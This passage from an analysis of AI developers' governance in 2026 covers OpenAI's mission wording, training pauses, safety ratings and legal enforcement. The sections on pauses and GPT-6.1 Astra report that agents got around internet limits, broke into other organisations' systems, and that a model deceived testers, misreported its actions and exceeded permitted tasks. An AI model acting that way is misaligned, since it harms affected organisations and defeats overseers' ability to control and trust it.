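The new sentence omits "safely" and the phrase about financial return. A scholar of nonprofits argues in The Conversation that OpenAI was signalling with this change that profit now mattered more than safety. But the new wording closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which the company wrote before it had outside investors. OpenAI may have just wanted to use the same sentence everywhere. It also still mentions safety when it explains the mission on its website.

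Dropping "safely" from the mission could matter because OpenAI Group's directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone. A director arguing for a delay could have pointed to that word before, but now has to argue that an unsafe model wouldn't benefit humanity. That shouldn't be hard if the danger is obvious, but it is harder when the evidence is mixed and a colleague replies that the model will also help to cure diseases.

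Investors didn't need to force this change on an unwilling charity, because the nonprofit filed the form itself.

### Training pauses

Companies can promise safety measures without spending anything until they have to keep the promise, so actions that cost them money are better evidence of their commitment to safety than their frameworks. Several companies held back work in the summer and autumn of 2026.

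OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and the finding that Astra might be critical. The pause in training intended for deployment lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

In late September OpenAI also halted training of its most capable models on tasks that involve external tools, such as a web browser. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, so in both accounts OpenAI acted only after a problem had occurred.

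Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff left the models in test environments that weren't properly closed off. Not For Private Gain reports that the same happened with Meta's models, but considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

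Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through his special shares, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) also reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Delaying a release gives up less than cancelling it, and Meta's delay may have been short. But it shows that an ordinary corporation controlled by its founder can hold back a model without a charity or trust requiring it.

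### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

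Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

Scrapping the release of version 6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than it sounds. The company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, so customers still had a recent OpenAI model to buy. A spokesperson said other models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI lost the extra revenue that version 6.1 would have earned over version 6, an amount outsiders can't estimate well.

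The defects would also have harmed customers first. Businesses don't want an agent with access to their files to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. A company governed entirely by investors might well have kept such a product off the market. OpenAI would face a harder choice over a model that worked perfectly for its customers but helped a few of them attack a hospital.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the company's own tests and standards in explaining the decision to the press. Press accounts don't mention the SSC. This delay can't be one of the committee's two formal delays, because its chair had already testified about those in May.

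### Who or what caused each act

The table lists the apparent cause of each act. Managers announced most of the acts, and directors may have had a role that the companies didn't disclose.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Apparent cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic | Wide release of Mythos | Managers, because of the model's hacking ability |
| June | Anthropic | Access to its newest models | The US government |
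| By July | OpenAI | Access to its newest Sol model | The US government |
| August | OpenAI | Some training and evaluation | Managers, after an incident and a warning under the company's framework |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | Managers, after incidents |
| September | OpenAI | Training with external tools | Managers, after incidents |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Managers, after internal tests |
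| Disclosed in September | Meta | A Muse model | Managers, citing safety and security |

The US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute says the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, within days of its public release. NDTV describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners, which began by 12 June and ended on 30 June. Both sources say the government cited national security. Anthropic had decided the model was safe enough to release, so the suspension is not evidence that the company restrained itself. The Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's newest Sol model.

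Incidents explain the other cases better than legal structure does. OpenAI is under a charity, Anthropic has a trust and Meta has a controlling founder, but all three had models that broke into other organisations' systems, and all three later paused or delayed something. Much less is known about costly restraint at Google DeepMind and xAI, which may have been less careful, had fewer incidents or disclosed less.

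No public account credits a board or a trust with any of these acts. In EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the two legal scholars who compared OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream maker describe the usual criticism of such overseers, that they will do too little because they gain nothing from pursuing the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees with shares. The 2026 record is consistent with that criticism, but also with managers having acted early enough that their overseers didn't need to. The scholars think overseers can also do too much, and count Sam Altman's dismissal as an example.

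### Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms

OpenAI and Anthropic behaved differently towards the US military. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic lost the contract, and the government later banned it from Pentagon work. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed it.

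Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that the companies' structures may help explain the difference. According to this argument, Anthropic's business itself exists to pursue a social mission. OpenAI's business increasingly earns the money while its charity gives some of it away, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. Managers at a company structured like OpenAI might feel that the charity is taking care of the mission for them.

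Strong oversight could plausibly make a company more likely to refuse. But OpenAI's charity has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust, so if oversight were the cause, OpenAI should have been more likely to refuse than Anthropic. The views of Dario Amodei and his co-founders could explain Anthropic's decision even if the trust had no influence on it.

Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the refusal might suggest. When an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Their different structures may still have affected how far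 each company went.

### The AI Now Institute's comparison

The most direct study is Lévesque's, which the AI Now Institute published on 19 November 2026. It compares how legal structure relates to conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also examines changes within OpenAI, which has been a charity, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation.

Lévesque starts from the three companies' shared belief that AI will affect society too much for ordinary corporate incentives to govern it. The companies adopted very different structures, but Lévesque concludes that, because AI takes so much capital, they all "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

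In *Coming Soon*, which announces the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission first. Listings also give activists some new tools, because shareholders can pressure a public company and securities law requires it to disclose more.

The study provides good evidence that structure alone doesn't force a company to honour its mission. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their pause pledges despite having a trust and a charity, respectively.

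A few cases count against the stronger claim that financial interest always overrides safety commitments. Anthropic lost a government contract over the limits it set, and OpenAI gave up a release. Both decisions could be explained as protecting the company's reputation, and so its long-term financial interest. But if every costly act is explained this way, nothing can count as a counterexample, and the claim can't be used to predict what a company will do next. A better version would specify how much money a company has to lose before it gives way. Anthropic could afford to refuse one customer because it had many others, but it is unknown whether it would refuse an investor it couldn't replace.

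The study's choice of companies also limits what we can learn from it about structure. All three claim a public mission, including Google DeepMind, whose parent is an ordinary corporation. If Google DeepMind behaves much like the other two, structure may not matter, or its founders' sense of mission may have had the same effect as a trust does elsewhere. Meta and xAI would have made a useful contrast.

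### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, includes Meta and xAI in its index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence from public documents and a company survey, covering 37 indicators in six areas for each of nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 to 4.3 (an A+).

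One of the six areas, governance, includes the company's legal structure among its indicators. A company controlled by a trust or a charity may therefore score higher even if it behaves no better. To remove this effect, the last column of the table averages only the other five areas, with their published letter grades converted back to points. These averages are approximate and a little low because the letters are rounded.

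| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Governance | Approximate score without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | 2.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | 0.5 |

(The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of grades and a C+ in its text. The score of 2.28 lies just below the usual value of a C+.)

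Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second with or without the governance grades, which gives some support to the idea that mission-bound companies are more careful. But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears when governance is left out. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all belong to ordinary corporations, and the gap between the best and worst of them is 1.36 points, more than twice the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The presence of a charity or trust can't explain the difference between Google DeepMind and xAI, and whatever does explain it seems to matter more.

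No company did well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. The reviewers called even the better efforts "entirely inadequate".

The index measures how open companies are better than it measures how careful they are. The Institute can't verify what companies tell it, and the experts have little basis for crediting a company that publishes little. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey, so part of its fall may reflect missing information. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and before the pauses that followed.

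*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that examines how models behave as autonomous agents. Leading models differed greatly, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. A company's choice to release its models openly may thus affect their safety more than its legal form does, and a charity could make that choice as easily as an ordinary corporation.

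### Why five companies are hard to compare

If structure had no effect and the order of the five companies in the index were random, the two mission-bound companies would still take the top two places one time in ten. Researchers normally want stronger evidence than that before ruling out chance. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic at all, because two companies are too small a sample.

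Comparing more companies wouldn't solve the problem that founders choose both the structure and the safety policy. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and would probably have tested their models carefully in an ordinary corporation too. Anthropic's trust may be a result of their caution and add little to it, at least while they are still in charge. Its effect would be easier to see after most of them had left.

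Competition can also hide the effect of a company's structure. If every developer is under pressure to move faster, a charity might slow the decline of its company's promises without stopping it. OpenAI might have weakened its framework further without a nonprofit above it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Four companies loosened their pledges, which shows that structure didn't outweigh the pressure they shared, though structure may still have had some effect.

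New laws also make the companies' commitments more alike. All five published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so a detailed framework is no longer much evidence of who controls a company. The same may soon be true of outside audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Charity-controlled and founder-controlled companies will then both have auditors, whether or not their directors want them.

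Researchers could learn more from a company that changes its structure while the same people run it, as Musk's xAI did twice. It began in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada corporation and became a benefit corporation the next month, with a stated purpose of having a positive effect on society. In May 2024 it quietly gave up that status, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). A year later it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation. No outside body had the power to object, so xAI kept the legal form only as long as Musk wanted it. The case is weaker evidence about safety, because xAI has weak ratings now and no comparable ones from its 13 months as a benefit corporation.

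OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025 and kept the same chief executive. The following year, after its nonprofit had lost some of its powers, it announced its training pauses and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The more likely reason for this caution is that its agents had broken into another company in the meantime, though a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that weaker nonprofit control was the cause.

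## Who outside the company can enforce a public mission?

Nobody outside xAI could object when it gave up its status as a benefit corporation. OpenAI can't drop its mission so quietly, because its nonprofit is a charity and two state attorneys general supervise it. Donors, shareholders, securities regulators and safety auditors can also put pressure on an AI developer, but most can enforce only something narrower than its mission.

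### State attorneys general

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors, and the people it exists to help are usually too scattered to do so. American states therefore rely on the attorney general to enforce a charity's mission. In California, a statute on charitable trusts, cited in the attorney general's memorandum with OpenAI, makes him primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. The statute also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so it applies to OpenAI's nonprofit even though it is incorporated in Delaware.

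If OpenAI broke the 2025 settlement, California could go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. The settlement memorandum sets no fines, so the court would most likely order OpenAI to do what it had promised. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could try to challenge the restructuring itself. But investors have since put more than $100 billion into the new company, and a judge would be reluctant to undo the deal they relied on. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made similar commitments a condition of her own statement of no objection and could also ask a court to enforce them.

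The settlement gives California some ways to monitor OpenAI. Senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice of a major change, and the 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the material facts. Bonta can hire experts to study the change at the nonprofit's expense, but he can't charge the nonprofit for experts to examine a dangerous model, because the clause covers only changes that require notice.

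Outsiders can check very little about whether OpenAI has kept its commitments. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them and could confirm that the company had kept five.

| Assessment in September 2026 | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; OpenAI Charter still published |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for directors |
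| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the company's board |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protection of teenagers; board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director, since appointed; first mission report |

"Presumed compliant" generally means the critics found no sign of a breach but had no way to look for one. The attorneys general may know more from their private meetings.

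In January 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was asking how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). When he accepted the revised plan that October, he said his office had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to prioritize safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In November 2026, he sued over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not the charity statute.

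These laws may be easier to use because Bonta has to show that OpenAI misled or endangered the public, which doesn't require a judge to decide what benefits humanity. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He could bring the same kind of claim against Meta or xAI, which aren't controlled by a charity. But changes to how OpenAI tests its models wouldn't make the nonprofit's directors more independent, and any penalty the nonprofit paid would come out of money meant for charitable work.

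Even an attorney general can struggle to get information from a company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, and his complaint describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

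Delaware has served its own investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2 November 2026). Other states have opened cases that don't depend on OpenAI being a charity. Alabama is investigating whether the attack broke its consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general had begun looking into user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). At least eight states have sued over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users.

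Attorneys general are also politicians who have to think about their state's economy. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reports that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. Economic concerns evidently didn't stop Bonta from suing, but a successor might worry more about driving the company away.

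The Economic Security Project quotes Teri Olle, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urging California's attorney general to revisit his settlement with OpenAI before the company lists on the stock market. He can't cancel it alone, because both sides must agree in writing to end it. To revisit it, he would have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise or given him false information, or persuade the company to accept new terms.

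### Donors and Musk's lawsuit

Donors are in a weaker position than attorneys general. American law generally leaves it to the state to make sure a charity uses donations properly, unless the donor attached conditions to the gift. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that he had given it $38 million for charitable purposes and that its leaders had turned the charity into a money-making business.

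Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at his expense, and Microsoft of helping. He asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A victory could also have forced OpenAI to change its structure.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims in May 2026.

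Jurors had to decide first whether each claim was filed too late and, if it was, skip the remaining questions on that claim, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury didn't rule on Musk's motives either. The result doesn't prevent an attorney general, who wasn't part of the case, from bringing a claim about the charity's assets.

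Musk said he would appeal, but by October 2026 he had not filed a notice of appeal. A party normally has to wait until the court has decided the whole case, and his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition were still undecided. The day after the verdict, he asked for an early final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal them separately, but the judge had not granted one by October.

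The competition claims concern exclusive deals between OpenAI and Microsoft and alleged limits on investors' freedom to back rivals. Gonzalez Rogers has questioned these claims because competition in AI is fierce. In July she appointed a mediator who can help the two sides settle the entire dispute. If they do, no court will have ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

The three-year limit is a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission, because a company can change gradually. OpenAI added a capped-profit arm in 2019, took a much larger Microsoft investment in 2023 and adopted a new structure in 2025. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting until the pattern is clear may mean missing the deadline. Musk was an unusual donor because he could pay for years of litigation and owned a rival that would have gained if he had won.

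### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so no attorney general supervises its mission as one would a charity's. Delaware law relies mainly on shareholders to enforce it. They can sue the directors for failing to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit, but only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or as a group. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

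Judging by its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion at the offering price of $83 a share. Before the listing, only a very large investor or a group of big shareholders could have sued, because a suit required a 2% stake, which would have cost about $34 billion at that price. After the listing, a $2 million holding was enough. That was about 24,100 shares at the offering price, which a well-funded campaign group could afford.

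OpenAI Group hasn't listed its shares, so the 2% rule still applies. At the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the nonprofit each own more than 2%, but the nonprofit can already replace the directors, and Microsoft has little reason to sue over a release that will make it money.

Winning a lawsuit is also much harder than being allowed to bring one. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. In the case of the model that might help an amateur attack a hospital, a board that read the test results and discussed the danger would probably win whether it released the model or delayed it. Shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the results. Shareholders can also use the same right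 to sue a board for sacrificing too much profit, so a more cautious board isn't necessarily safer from lawsuits.

The public can't sue to enforce the balance, because under Delaware law directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the company's public benefit. The hospital could sue Anthropic over damage from the attack, as it could sue any careless company, but not over the board's failure to consider hospitals. It could gain that right by buying $2 million of Anthropic's shares.

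Campaigners are also trying legal routes that don't depend on a company's mission. A few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX pause AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control their systems.

### Securities regulators and OpenAI's listing

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell investors. By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, which lets the SEC review a draft before the public sees it. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company should be ready to list in 2027 (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, it was aiming for the first half of that year (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

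The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. Writing for the coalition in July, Bracy and Aguilar argued that many investors would be surprised to learn that a charity controls the company. They also objected to an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies. Bonta's office had told them in reply to a public records request that it was still investigating OpenAI.

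The SEC could make OpenAI disclose that its nonprofit has the power to delay a profitable product, but it could not make the nonprofit use that power. Once OpenAI had disclosed this clearly, the SEC would have done its job, even if the nonprofit never delayed anything. The disclosure would still be useful, because shareholders who had read it would find it harder to claim later that a delay for safety had cheated them.

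A listing could also reveal details that critics have sought since the restructuring. Companies normally have to file their charter and most important contracts with a prospectus. Those contracts could include the agreement that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right, and the one under which the company lends staff to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights and the nonprofit's power to appoint directors will survive the listing. If OpenAI had to weaken the nonprofit's special shares to attract buyers, California would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agreed.

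### Safety laws and outside auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The law applies to every large developer, so a careful company doesn't have to worry that its rivals can skip the same steps.

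The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. The publicity from a case would probably worry the company more than the fine.

SB 53 also leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, so OpenAI could respond by publishing a narrower framework than the one it already had. How strong the law is in practice therefore depends partly on how demanding a framework the board approves. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics think OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but this is hard to prove when the company wrote the rules itself.

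From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties to publish safety rules and report incidents. Illinois has passed a law on outside audits. In September 2026, leading developers also signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it.

OpenAI will let four outside organisations into the company to study experimental models, unfinished versions, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo Research will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding bad behaviour, but only in models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance. This is much better access than testers get from a finished product, but it is weaker than an inspection, in which the inspector could choose to examine the training run the company least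 wanted to show.

These laws and auditors can't fully replace internal oversight, partly because courts are slow. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The SSC could have demanded stronger isolation while the tests were still running, but only if someone had told it about the problem. The federal government can act faster, as it did when it suspended Anthropic's model in June, but it was protecting national security, not either company's mission.

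Safety laws also don't cover parts of a mission that have little to do with dangerous models. No state requires a developer to share the wealth from AGI with all of humanity or to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could ask a court to hold the nonprofit's directors to its charitable purpose. At Anthropic, the directors and the people who elect them make that kind of decision.

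Outside auditors could strengthen internal oversight most if the overseers hired them. In ordinary financial audits, the company pays, but independent directors choose the auditor and receive its findings. The SSC could choose OpenAI's safety auditors in the same way, and Anthropic's trust could ask for the same right. Managers then couldn't dismiss auditors over findings they disliked.
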